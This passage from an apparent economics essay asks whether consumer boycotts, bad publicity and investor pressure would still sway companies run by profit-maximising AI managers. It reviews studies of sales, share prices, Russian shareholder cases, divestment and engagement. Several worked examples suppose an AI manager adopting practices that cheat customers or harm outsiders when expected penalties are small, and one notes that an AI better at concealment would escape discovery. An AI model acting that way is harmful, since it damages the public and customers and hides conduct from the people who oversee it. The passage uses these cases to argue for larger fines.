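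These responses don't depend on an executive feeling embarrassed. A profit-seeking AI manager could publish good news at almost no cost, and if that worked, it would have reason to prefer it to an expensive concession. McDonnell and King measured how companies responded, not whether the response restored their reputations, but there is some evidence from supermarkets that good news helps sales. In *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (2026), Meier, Servaes and colleagues found that American shoppers bought more from companies with strong environmental and social records, and that this effect was larger for companies that advertised heavily. Weaknesses in a company's record had no clear effect on sales unless the press reported more bad news about it. A company that publicises its good works may therefore lose very little if the press isn't reporting its failings.

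### What shoppers do after bad news

Researchers can now check what people buy instead of asking them what they would do. Most of the studies look for changes in shopping after news about a company's environmental, social or governance (ESG) conduct. Bad ESG news is much more common than an organised boycott, so the studies measure a weaker form of pressure than King did.

*Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026) found no significant change in shop visits on average. People in the counties most concerned about ESG issues went less often, while those in the least concerned counties went more often. The fall in the concerned counties was modest and disappeared within six weeks. News in national or global media did reduce visits by the average consumer. The study covered more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020 and used card records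 as well as visits, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* (2026). The change was often less than one visit a day per store.

Another study of visits was less discouraging for campaigners. Duan, Li and Michaely (2022), in *Consumer Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, used mobile phone location data and found that fewer people visited a company's shops in the month after bad news. The later draft, *Consumers' Reaction to Corporate ESG Performance* (2023), covers 266 listed companies between January 2018 and September 2020. It puts the fall at about 1.2% for a company with one incident in the month, compared with companies with none, and the lost visits did not come back. The draft estimates that a 1% change in visits goes with a 0.43% change in sales, so a 1.2% fall in visits would mean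 losing roughly half a percent of sales.

A study of supermarket scanner data from about 50,000 American shops found no consistent change in purchases after most bad news about companies' social conduct, according to a 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. But after 76 highly visible events, weekly sales of the brand involved fell by 5.8% for four weeks.

Meier and colleagues used the same kind of scanner data for 2008 to 2019 and found a bigger reaction. Each additional negative story about a company was associated with a fall of about 1.1% in its products' monthly sales over the following months. Sales did not fall before the stories appeared, which makes it less likely that the company was already in decline. Sales of products hit by bad news fell by about 10% compared with similar products whose makers had none. Companies did not cut prices to win customers back.

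Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, instead studied 117 events in which companies took sides on a divisive issue such as racial justice or gun control. They used data from a payment card company that handles about a fifth of American consumer spending, and guessed each cardholder's side from donations to political and charitable organisations. When a quarter of consumers had heard about a company's stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company in the following month, and donors who disagreed spent 11% less. Total revenue rose by about 3%. The gap in spending between supporters and opponents shrank over time but was still there a year later.

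| Study | Evidence | Average effect | Larger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dube and colleagues | Shop visits and card records, over 500 companies | None | Falls in concerned counties and after national coverage |
| CLS Blue Sky Blog | Scanner sales, about 50,000 shops | None | −5.8% for four weeks after 76 highly visible events |
| *Consumers' Reaction to Corporate ESG Performance* | Shop visits, 266 companies | −1.2% | Three times larger for companies with no incidents in the past year |
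| Meier and colleagues | Scanner sales, 132 companies | −1.1% per story | About −10% against matched products |
| Conway and Boxell | Card spending, 117 public stances | +3% if a quarter of consumers heard | −11% among opposed donors |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether shoppers heard the news and knew which products it concerned. Meier and colleagues studied large, publicly traded American companies, while the earlier scanner study included many small, private and foreign ones. Someone who reads about a factory abroad may not know which products on the shelf came from it. The earlier study also covered social issues but not environmental ones. Even so, it found that shoppers reacted to the roughly 3% of events that received unusual press attention.

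The two estimates from Meier and colleagues, 1.1% and 10%, differ because they measure different things. The 1.1% is the effect of one additional story. The researchers regard it as a lower bound because their method removes any damage that lasts for a whole calendar year. The 10% comes from comparing companies in trouble with companies that had received no bad news in that month or the six months before. Companies in trouble often have several stories at once, so the 10% should not be read as the effect of a single story.

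The two studies of shop visits are harder to reconcile because both used phone data from almost the same years. But they cover different sets of companies and may have used different comparisons. The study that found a lasting fall compared each shop with others in the same industry and county, which removes much of the local noise. It also found that the reaction was about 75% stronger where a rival had a shop nearby. A national average that mixes shops with and without close rivals could easily hide such an effect.

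Opposing reactions explain much of the rest. Conway and Boxell's approach can be reduced to one line:

change in revenue = A × (s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂)

A is the share of consumers who hear about the company's stance. Each s is the share of revenue that comes from one group, supporters or opponents, and each r is how much that group changes its spending once it hears. If each group provides half the revenue and behaves like the donors in the study, revenue rises by 4%, which is half of 19% minus half of 11%. Revenue falls only if opponents provide more than about 63% of it. If they provide 80%, it falls by 5%, or by 1% if only one consumer in twenty has heard instead of one in four.

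Ordinary customers react less strongly than people who give money to causes, so real figures would usually be smaller. But an AI manager with access to sales records could make this calculation before taking a public position, and human-run companies already seem to behave as if they had. Conway and Boxell found that the views of a company's customers and employees predicted its stances best, while its board's views predicted them poorly. This is evidence against the idea that directors mostly use companies to express their own values, at least on public controversies.

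### Buycotts, and companies that lost customers

In 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of beans and other Hispanic foods, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott. Supporters responded with a buycott, in which people deliberately buy more from a company because they support what others are boycotting it for. More than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, so anyone following the news would have expected Goya to suffer.

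The chief executive's claim that sales had risen by 1,000% is not reliable, but sales did rise. Conway and Boxell summarise a study in which Goya's sales rose in places with many likely supporters, without a corresponding fall in places with many likely opponents, so the company gained overall in the following weeks. Many of the people calling for a boycott may never have bought much from Goya. King makes the same point about animal rights activists who boycott the fried chicken chain KFC. A manager who relied on headlines would have forecast a loss, but checking who bought Goya's products might have prevented that mistake.

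Walmart had the opposite result when it publicly supported stricter gun control. Visits rose in counties where people probably agreed and fell where they probably did not, and the overall effect was negative.

Bud Light lost customers in 2023 when conservatives boycotted it over a marketing partnership with a transgender influencer, and the company backed away from the partnership. Beer is easy to boycott because a drinker only has to pick up a different can. The boycott hurt Bud Light badly but did much less damage to its owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, which sells many other brands. Fortune reported in March 2024 that the group's revenue had grown in the latest quarter because it had raised prices.

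In 2023 conservatives boycotted Target, a large American retailer, over its clothing and other products for Pride Month. Its total sales fell by 5% in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *These Product Boycotts Actually Scared Companies Into Paying Attention* (2025). It is uncertain how much of the fall the boycott caused. An analyst at the research firm GlobalData told Fortune that Target's troubles were probably due to shoppers cutting back on things they didn't need, which Target sells a lot of. Target reduced its range of Pride products anyway.

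In early 2025 Target also ended several diversity programmes, saying it had met its goals, and this time the programmes' supporters organised a boycott. Fewer people visited its shops, but Target had not reversed the decision when Yahoo Finance's *Did the Target boycott work?* reviewed the campaign. The University of Iowa said in July 2026 that Target had not recovered from its loss of customers who support LGBTQ rights, while Jost (2026), in *Do Consumer Boycotts Work?*, pointed to better results for the first quarter of that year. Both could be right, since one good quarter need not make up for several bad ones.

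Target lost customers in both the 2023 and 2025 boycotts but conceded only in 2023, so lost sales alone do not explain what it did. Its managers may have sympathised more with one side. Or they may have calculated that restoring the diversity programmes would bring back the conservative boycott without guaranteeing that the customers who had left would return. An AI manager could reach the same conclusion.

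### Fear of losses still to come

King's results are only weak evidence that a company that gives in to a boycott while its sales hold up does so because its executives are embarrassed. The company may give in early to avoid losing sales, just as Baron thought companies change their policies to avoid becoming targets, so a successful boycott may never show up in the sales figures. King advised highly regarded companies to concede early, before coverage overwhelms them. That advice is about money and reputation, and a computer could follow it.

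*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models a contest between a company, activists and a regulator in which embarrassment plays no part. The activists accept losses to keep a boycott going because it makes the company more likely to change its conduct. When a regulator is present, the company may change voluntarily to avoid a stricter rule, and activists boycott partly to make such a rule more likely. The company responds to what it expects to happen next, so it may concede even if sales have not fallen.

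If fear of future losses explains King's findings, an AI manager should respond to boycotts too. But it would respond to losses it had good reason to expect, and the purchase studies suggest these are often small. Suppose a company sells $1bn of goods a year, makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and faces a boycott over a practice that adds $5m a year to its profit. If sales fall by 5.8% for four weeks, the company loses about $4.5m of sales and $1.3m of profit, so an AI manager would keep the practice. If sales fall by 10% for six months, as they might on the larger estimate from Meier and colleagues, the company loses $50m of sales and $15m of profit, and the AI manager would end the practice.

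The AI manager's decision therefore depends on which study it believes and how it treats rare disasters. If it also allowed for a 1 in 50 chance of losing a fifth of the year's sales, as a very unlucky brand might, its expected losses would rise by $4m in sales and $1.2m in profit. On the smaller estimate, it would still keep the practice.

King said in 2017 that companies might do better to wait out boycotts, because controversies now follow one another so quickly. Danye Wang, who worked on the study of more than 500 companies, also suggested riding out the protest until customers return. If executives have been giving way to boycotts that would have cost them little, then boycotts have succeeded partly because executives overestimated the danger. An AI manager that had read the research would be less likely to make that mistake, so campaigners would lose some of their influence even if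 embarrassment had never played any role.

Investors may already be learning to tell serious threats from minor ones. Meier and colleagues found that the market's reaction to bad news predicted a company's later sales, but only if investors had seen similar news about the same company before. An AI manager would have much more to learn from than one company's history, but it might apply supermarket data to products that supermarkets don't sell. The researchers warn against extending their results to companies that sell to other businesses.

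There is some direct evidence that losing customers changes companies' behaviour. In the phone-location study by Duan and colleagues, companies that were losing customers after bad news later improved their environmental and social performance more than companies under less pressure. This is what we would expect if lost sales drive the change, but embarrassment could also explain it, because a company that loses many customers has probably also had a lot of bad press.

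### When AI does the shopping

AI may also do the shopping. AI shopping agents, which choose or buy goods for people, could make boycotts much stronger or almost irrelevant.

According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, shoppers rarely react to misconduct because they often don't know about it, acting on it requires some sacrifice, and thousands of incidents a year are too many to remember while shopping. An AI agent could deal with most of this. It could check every product against a list of companies its owner wants to avoid, find a substitute at a similar price, and keep doing so long after its owner had forgotten the story. Apps such as Buycott already let shoppers scan a barcode to look up the manufacturer, but shoppers have to remember to scan. An agent could also notice that a drinker who had given up Bud Light was now buying another beer from the same brewer.

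In the example above, a boycott that cut sales by 5.8% for four weeks cost the company $4.5m in sales. If customers who account for 5% of sales told their agents to avoid the company for a year, and the agents always found a substitute, it would lose $50m in sales. Even an AI manager with no sense of shame would take that loss seriously, and could forecast it more easily than human moods.

However, agents would carry out buycotts just as faithfully. On divisive issues, boycotts and buycotts might cancel out, as they often do now, but with more money on each side. Boycotts would gain most on issues where few people support the company, such as pollution or child labour.

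Most people may never tell their shopping agents to avoid a boycotted company. Someone who asks for the cheapest washing powder will get it, whoever makes it. At present a shopper may at least hesitate over a product because of something she read that morning, and an agent that looks only at price and quality would remove that hesitation. Whether boycotts survived would then depend partly on the settings that agents come with. A retailer that supplies its own agent has little reason to let shoppers exclude goods it wants to sell.

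If shopping agents relied on ratings of corporate conduct, an AI manager could find the cheapest way to raise its company's rating, which might not involve treating people better. Thousands of agents using the same rating would all make the same mistake, whereas human shoppers are hard to satisfy with a better rating because they each have their own reasons for being angry.

### What would settle the question

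King's research covers press coverage and concessions but does not directly measure the sales each boycott cost. The purchase studies measure spending in detail, but most do not record whether the company gave way. Researchers could start by combining the two kinds of data. For each boycott, they could estimate the loss a careful forecaster would have expected the day before the company responded, then compare companies that faced the same expected loss but different kinds of coverage.

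The most useful comparison would be between stories about the company and stories that name and criticise its chief executive. If companies with the same expected loss concede more often when the press criticises the executive, the harm to her personally is part of the reason, and an AI manager would probably not respond to that. If naming her makes no difference, fear of losses is the simpler explanation. Journalists tend to name executives in the worst scandals, so the researchers would need to control for how serious the conduct was.

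Researchers could also give an AI manager the files a company had before it decided how to respond to a real boycott, and ask it to maximise profit. The boycotts would have to be too recent for the model to have learned how they ended. If the AI conceded about as often as the human managers had, profit forecasts alone could explain most of what boycotts achieve. If it conceded much less often, the human managers must have been responding to something else, either personal embarrassment or an exaggerated fear of losing customers. The comparison between stories that name the executive and stories that don't would help to show which.

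## What bad publicity costs a company

Bad publicity can cost a company money even if nobody organises a boycott. When investors learn of misconduct, they expect the company to pay fines, and they may also expect customers to leave and lenders to charge more. Reputational loss is an estimate of these last two effects, calculated as the fall in the company's value after the misconduct comes to light, minus fines, damages and the correction of false accounts.

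A profit-seeking AI manager would respond to a loss from bad publicity if it were large enough. Economists have found very large losses when a company cheats its customers or investors, but usually little or no loss when it harms anyone else.

### From a share price to a reputational loss

The calculation starts with an event study, the method King used for boycotts. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied it to companies punished by British financial regulators. They predicted each share's normal return from 260 days of earlier trading:

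expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift when the market stands still, and β is how strongly it follows the market. Armour and colleagues added up the abnormal returns (actual minus expected) for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after. They turned the total into money and subtracted the penalties:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fine − compensation

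Suppose a company is worth £10bn, its α is zero and its β is 1.2. Over the three days the market rises by 0.5%, so the company's shares should rise by 0.6%, but they fall by 2.4%. The abnormal return is −3%, a loss of £300m. If the regulator fines the company £10m and orders it to pay customers £30m, the reputational loss is the remaining £260m, which is what investors think the company will lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will deal with it on worse terms.

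The result depends on knowing when investors heard the news. American cases tend to come out in stages over several years, as an investigation leads to charges, a settlement and then private lawsuits. Britain was a better place to measure the effect because its regulators announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, and shareholders there almost never sued, so all the news came out on one day. Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies. They kept 40 of those 83 after removing cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was still unknown, the company had changed hands or other news might have moved the shares.

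### What the estimates show

The largest estimated losses follow false accounting. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases that the American authorities began between 1978 and 2002. Companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. Of that loss, 24.5% only corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, 8.8% reflected expected legal penalties, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation.

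For a company worth $1bn, a loss of this size would be $380m, made up of $93m for the correction, $33m for legal penalties and $253m for reputation. The penalties that courts and regulators imposed on the companies averaged only $23.5m, and in most cases the company paid no fine or settlement. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that a business makes a mistake if it weighs only the legal penalties.

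In Britain, investors took announcements of fines more seriously than newspapers did. In 2009 *The Times* compared the threat of a fine from the Financial Services Authority, then the main regulator, to the quarterly phone bill. Armour and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 1.68% more than expected when fines were announced. The reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together.

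Share prices reacted differently depending on whom the company had harmed. In 26 of the 40 cases, it had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling mortgage endowment policies or delaying news that shareholders needed, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14 cases, the company had harmed outsiders, people who did not trade with it, and its shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. Regulators had not been more lenient about harm to outsiders, since the average fine was 0.19% of the company's value in those cases and 0.13% in the others.

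The 14 cases are a weak test of the effect of public anger. Seven were failures to report transactions properly, which few people outside finance would have heard about. Four more concerned weak checks against money laundering. Armour and colleagues explain the rise in the shares by suggesting that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing worse.

Pollution is a better test because it does make people angry. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties. Bigger penalties went with bigger losses. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and share prices fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. The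 size of the fall did not depend on the type of harm or on who brought the case.

| Study | Cases | Who was harmed | Abnormal fall in share price | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpoff and colleagues on false accounts | 585 in the United States, 1978–2002 | Investors | 38% | About two-thirds of the fall |
| Armour and colleagues | 26 in Britain, 2001–2011 | Customers or investors | 2.62% | 2.31% of company value |
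| Armour and colleagues | 14 in Britain, 2001–2011 | Outsiders | None | None |
| Karpoff and colleagues on pollution | 478 in the United States, 1980–2000 | Mostly outsiders | 1.69% at the first allegation | Not distinguishable from zero |

The useful comparison is between the fall and the legal penalty within each study. The 38% and the 2.62% can't be compared to judge how much investors dislike each kind of misconduct, because false accounts are often a sign that a business is failing, and the American study added up falls over a long series of announcements.

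### Why harm to outsiders costs so little

A customer who learns that an insurer mis-sold policies to other people has reason to think it might do the same to her. She may leave or insist on better terms, and so may suppliers and lenders. Someone who reads that her bank was careless about money laundering doesn't have that worry, because the bank may still treat her well. The people harmed by the carelessness have reason to be angry, but they aren't the bank's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

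Evidence from companies that published false accounts supports this explanation. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that rely more on implicit contracts, which are promises that a court would not enforce. For example, a manufacturer's assurance that it will still supply spare parts in ten years has value only if buyers trust it.

The shares might instead have fallen because the company had to give up a profitable practice. To test this, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. The reputational loss was no larger for the first group, and it did not depend on the size of the fine. Investors seem to have been estimating legal costs in the pollution cases and the loss of customers' trust in the mis-selling cases.

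Mirova points out that social media, sustainable investing and compulsory disclosure might all have made investors more sensitive to pollution since the pollution sample ended in 2000. But when Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, they found that share prices fell by less than before and that the reputational loss was still not distinguishable from zero. Legal penalties had risen in money terms but had shrunk relative to the value of the companies.

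Evidence from outside environmental law shows that harming outsiders can be expensive for a company, but mainly in the few cases that attract exceptional attention. King found that boycotts lower share prices, and many of those boycotts concerned discrimination or the environment rather than cheated customers. In the scanner study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, shoppers reacted more strongly to some kinds of harm to outsiders, such as human rights abuses, than to other misconduct. Financial analysts lowered their long-term growth forecasts and share price targets more often after the most visible events, but not after less visible ones.

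The researchers think analysts expected companies to respond with costly steps, such as making social commitments. If so, part of the fall in value is the expected cost of giving way. A company whose AI manager was known to ignore such campaigns might suffer a smaller fall, which would make ignoring them even cheaper.

### Publicity and regulators in Russia

If harm to outsiders usually costs a company so little, it is puzzling that companies ever give way over it. Shell and Coca-Cola both did, although the Brent Spar did not endanger Shell's customers and Coca-Cola's refrigerators did not harm its drinkers in any way they could notice. Both companies may have feared being among the few that lose a lot of sales, or their managers may have been embarrassed. Publicity may also bring in a regulator or politician with powers the campaigners lack.

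The best evidence on the third possibility comes from the Russian study by Dyck and colleagues. The victims were minority shareholders rather than outsiders, so the study doesn't directly show why companies give in over pollution. But Russian courts were too weak and corrupt to protect those shareholders, which makes it easier to see what publicity does when victims have little other recourse.

The researchers took their cases from a weekly bulletin in which the investment bank Troika Dialog listed actions that might hurt outside shareholders. The bulletin ran until July 2002, when the bank's clients, who disliked the bad publicity, persuaded it to stop. The researchers kept 98 of the 480 entries from 1998 to 2002, removing repeats, minor events and unclear cases. In one case, shareholders of the oil company Tomskneft arrived for a meeting about a share issue that would shrink their stakes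 and found a note on the wall saying the meeting had moved to a town two or three hours' drive from Moscow.

For each case, Dyck and colleagues counted articles in the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* from a month before the event to two months after it, then checked whether the company's decision stood. Shareholders won full redress in 11 cases and partial redress in 17. They won at least partial redress in 59% of the 17 cases that either newspaper covered, but in only 22% of the rest. The researchers estimate that each additional article raised the chance of reversal by five percentage points.

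Bigger scandals get more newspaper coverage and may be more likely to end in a reversal anyway. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of a scandal's size, the researchers used the shares that the Hermitage Fund held at the end of 1998. The fund lobbied journalists only about companies in which it had money at stake, so those companies received more coverage than similar companies outside its portfolio. Hermitage had bought the shares before most of the violations took place and before it adopted its press strategy, so it could not have chosen them in anticipation of a scandal that would interest journalists. When the researchers used only the differences in coverage that these holdings predicted, they still found an effect of coverage, and the estimate was larger.

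This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the holdings affected the outcome solely through the press. That may not hold, because Hermitage also sued companies and rallied other investors, for example by gathering enough votes to demand an independent audit of Gazprom. The lawsuits probably did little directly. Bill Browder, who ran the fund, said it had lost 31 of its first 32, but that newspapers printed about fifty times as many words when a suit began as when a court dismissed it. Rallying investors is harder to rule out as a separate influence, although publicity helped with that too.

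Coverage in Russian newspapers made no measurable difference. One explanation is that readers distrusted them because rival business groups used them to attack each other. The researchers could test this with *Vedomosti*, a Russian-language daily that was a joint venture of the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. It shared their reputation but had a Russian audience, and its coverage made no difference either. The effect apparently depended on foreigners reading the story, especially investors and officials in Britain and the United States.

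Companies also seem to have learned that violations would bring trouble. In early 1999, about 15% of the companies in Hermitage's portfolio committed a violation in a half-year, compared with 4% of other companies. By the end of the study period, the rates had fallen to zero and under 1%, respectively. Russia's recovery from its 1998 default may have contributed, but the fall was much steeper at the companies Hermitage was watching.

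### Who gave way, and to whom

Of the 28 successful cases, a regulator or a court ended the dispute in ten, and politicians did in four. In eight, the company gave way to substantial opposition, such as a large creditor or a rival shareholder. In the other six, the company seems to have changed course by itself, and the researchers found it harder to say what part the press had played.

Publicity can push a regulator to act because it makes inaction embarrassing. In Russia it also protected a frightened official. Browder said that Dmitry Vasiliev, the head of the securities commission, feared what powerful businessmen might do to him if he was seen to start a fight with them. Vasiliev asked Hermitage several times to raise particular points in the press so that he could respond to them. Criticism of the electricity company UES in foreign newspapers also let President Putin act against its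 chairman, a political rival, without seeming to attack a reformer whom the West admired.

The even division between officials and companies is limited evidence about publicity, because only ten of the 28 cases had any coverage in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* during the months that the researchers counted. Officials or courts ended six of those ten and the companies ended four. Of the eight companies that gave way to opposition, only one had been in either paper. The researchers offer the truck maker Kamaz as an example of the press strengthening a company's opponents, but they counted no articles about its case in either paper. Other newspapers or later stories may have helped, but on these counts foreign publicity worked more often through officials than through companies.

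Ten cases are too few to support a precise proportion, and the setting was unusual. After the 1998 default, Russian companies badly needed foreign money. Hermitage was a credible source because it held its shares for a long time and had nothing to gain from a falling price. Dyck and colleagues warn that a similar fund would have more trouble with companies that ran their own publicity campaigns. They also found that coverage works only against conduct that breaks widely accepted norms, and it is harder to show that a disputed practice breaks them than that theft from shareholders does.

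### ActionAid's campaign over tax disclosure

Tax avoidance is closer to the kind of harm the Russian study leaves out, since the cost falls on the public. British law required companies to list all their subsidiaries, including those in tax havens, but many of the hundred largest listed companies did not. The charity ActionAid publicised this and pressed them to comply. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2016) compared the companies ActionAid had criticised with others in the same share index. The criticised companies disclosed more of their subsidiaries, and their tax expense rose relative to the others.

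The companies already had a legal duty to disclose their subsidiaries, so the campaign mainly made it more likely that somebody would enforce a neglected rule. A profit-seeking AI manager would have reason to comply once enforcement became likely. The higher tax expense needs a different explanation, because much tax avoidance is legal and nobody had ordered the companies to pay more. They may have worried that a published list of subsidiaries would show tax inspectors where to look, or that customers would object. Their directors may also have disliked seeing their companies described as tax dodgers. Figures on tax expense don't show which of these motives mattered.

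### What an AI manager would make of the figures

Suppose an AI manager runs a listed company worth £10bn and is told to maximise its value. It is considering two practices, each worth £20m to the company. The first would cheat customers. On the British averages, discovery would cost 2.62% of the company's value, or £262m, so the practice is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 8%. The second would harm outsiders. The average fine in such cases was 0.19% of the company's value, or £19m, with no reputational loss, so the AI manager would adopt this practice even if it were certain to be caught.

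These averages come from a few dozen cases and would not fit every company, but the gap between them is wide. Publicity about cheated customers works even if the manager feels no shame, because the penalty comes from how customers, lenders and investors respond. Publicity about harm to outsiders carries no such penalty on average, so a human manager who refuses to cause that harm probably has reasons other than the company's money.

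The route through regulators depends on an official who can be embarrassed or who wants cover to act, so it doesn't need a manager who feels shame either. That official is still human when AI replaces the company's managers. Publicity can raise the chance of enforcement and, as Dyck and colleagues point out, the size of the penalty where a jury or an official has discretion over the amount. Both effects matter to an AI manager forecasting what a practice will cost.

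In 14 of the Russian successes, half the total, the company itself gave way, but we can't tell which kind of pressure was responsible. The owners of Russian companies wanted cheaper foreign finance, which an AI manager would want too. They also wanted invitations to Davos, seats on the boards of foreign museums and a good name in case they ever had to seek asylum abroad. Newspaper articles threatened all of these together, and the study can't measure them separately. In the six cases where the press's role is unclear, publicity may have played no part.

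AI managers might also change the size of the penalty for cheating customers. After a scandal, a company can dismiss the people responsible and promise to do better. If an AI manager had cheated customers, the company could replace it, but customers of every other company using the same model would have reason to wonder whether it was cheating them too. The reputational loss could spread far beyond the company that was caught, and the model's developer would have a strong interest in preventing that. But an AI manager that was better at concealment would be less likely to be discovered, and without discovery there is no penalty. Karpoff, Lee and Martin could measure losses only at companies that the authorities had caught, and their estimate of how many escape is very rough.

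These figures imply that fines for harming outsiders should be larger. In a VoxEU column about their British results, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that penalties should be much greater where the victims do not trade with the company. They noted that later penalties on banks for misconduct in the LIBOR and foreign exchange markets were far larger than those in their study. In the example above, if regulators caught one such practice in four, the fine would have to exceed £80m to deter the AI manager, about four times the average of £19m. A campaign that doubled the chance of being caught would halve the fine needed. But at the average fine, no amount of publicity would deter a £20m practice, because the fine would be less than the gain even if the company were certain to be caught.

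## Pressure from investors

Most investors in the share price studies were only reacting to news, but investors can also set out to change a company's conduct. They can sell their shares in protest, talk to the managers and put proposals to a vote, or try to replace the directors.

Investors who sell their holdings hurt a company mainly by making it more expensive to raise money. Shareholders can vote and contest board seats because they have legal rights as owners, which don't depend on who or what manages the company. But managers often give in before a vote because they fear losing their jobs, and an AI manager may not have that fear.

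### Selling the shares

When a university sells its shares in an oil company, another investor pays for them, and the oil company loses no money. The sale matters to the company only if the new owner makes different demands, or if the share price falls far enough to raise the cost of capital, the return investors require for financing the company. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, think the new owners are unlikely to be more demanding, because the investors who cared most have left.

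They then worked out how much selling raises the cost of capital. If investors weigh return against risk in the usual textbook way, the rise is approximately

M × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

M is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The targeted companies make up a fraction d of the market, and investors holding a fraction s of the money refuse to own them. In the last term, ρ is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of the rest of the market.

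The fraction s/(1 − s) reflects how many extra shares the remaining investors must take on, and (1 − ρ²) reflects how much risk those shares add. If oil shares rise and fall almost in step with everything else, holding more of them adds very little risk, so investors need only a tiny discount to buy them.

Berk and van Binsbergen put s at just under 2% in the United States and d at about a quarter, and they found a very high correlation, ρ. If M is 6% and ρ is 0.93, the formula gives 0.06 × 0.25 × 0.0204 × 0.135, or about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Their baseline estimate is 0.44 basis points.

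At 0.44 basis points, a company that has raised $1bn pays an extra $44,000 a year. The company in the first worked example expected to lose $2m through higher financing costs, which would require about $45bn of capital. The researchers think that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to make a real difference. With s at 80%, the same formula gives about 80 basis points. Stanford Graduate School of Business' interview with them, *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, reports that the effect was still only 8 basis points when they used a trade group's much higher estimate of how much money follows social criteria.

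Another test of the prediction used an index of socially responsible companies that the world's largest social index fund tracks. A company's share price barely moved when the index added or dropped it.

Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, by contrast, consider the financial impact of investor boycotts substantial. They studied "sin stocks", such as tobacco and gambling companies, which have earned higher returns than their risk seems to justify. They attribute the excess to a "boycott risk premium", the extra return investors demand for holding stocks that others shun. But the impact also reaches companies that nobody is boycotting. A company that pays part of the premium whatever it does has less reason to reform, so even a large premium may give campaigners little leverage.

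The campaign against apartheid in the 1980s is the best-known test of investor pressure. According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares by the end of the decade. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that the pressure had little discernible effect on South African markets or on the value of banks and companies with operations there. Its evidence included ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). South Africa was too small a part of most companies' business for investors to care.

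Companies nevertheless left South Africa. One explanation is that their managers were tired of protests and hostile questions, which an AI manager would not be. Another is that even a small nuisance is a good reason to close a business that contributes almost nothing to profits, and an AI manager could reach the same conclusion. Share prices hardly moved, so they don't show which explanation is right.

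### When voting beats selling

Suppose a company could stop polluting a river for $10m, and the pollution does $50m of harm. An investor who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $100 if it cleaned up. If she values each dollar other people gain at a thousandth of a cent to herself, the net benefit of $40m is worth $400 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. If she sells her shares instead, somebody else owns them and the pollution continues.

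Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) prove in *Exit versus Voice* that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting leads to the best outcome for society. Selling shares and boycotting products do so only if everybody is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, they vote against cleaning up pollution. Selling and boycotting are then more effective than voting, though none of the three generally leads to the best outcome.

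The theory works even if the manager has no feelings, as long as it carries out the result of the vote, and an AI could do that as well as a person. But most votes on social questions at American companies are only advisory, and large fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of their investors. Whether a slightly generous public gets what it wants therefore depends on how those fund managers vote and on why a company would follow an advisory vote.

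### Private talks

Large investors usually begin with a letter or a meeting in which they ask for something, such as a report on emissions or a change in how the company treats suppliers. If the company refuses, they can submit a shareholder proposal, a request that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. They often withdraw it if the company offers a concession before the vote.

*Active Ownership* by Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), the best-known study of this process, uses the private records of a large institutional investor that pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. The investor made 2,152 attempts and succeeded in 18% of them, after about a year and a half on average. Success was more likely at companies that had a reputation to protect and could afford to make the change.

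The companies' shares did better than expected after the successful attempts and about as well as expected after the failures. If conceding raised a company's value, a profit-seeking AI manager might have agreed to more of the requests than the human managers did, because some of their refusals would have come from pride or inertia. But companies presumably accepted the requests that suited them and refused the expensive ones, so the returns don't show that the 82% they refused were worth accepting. The records also come from a single investor, which chose its own targets.

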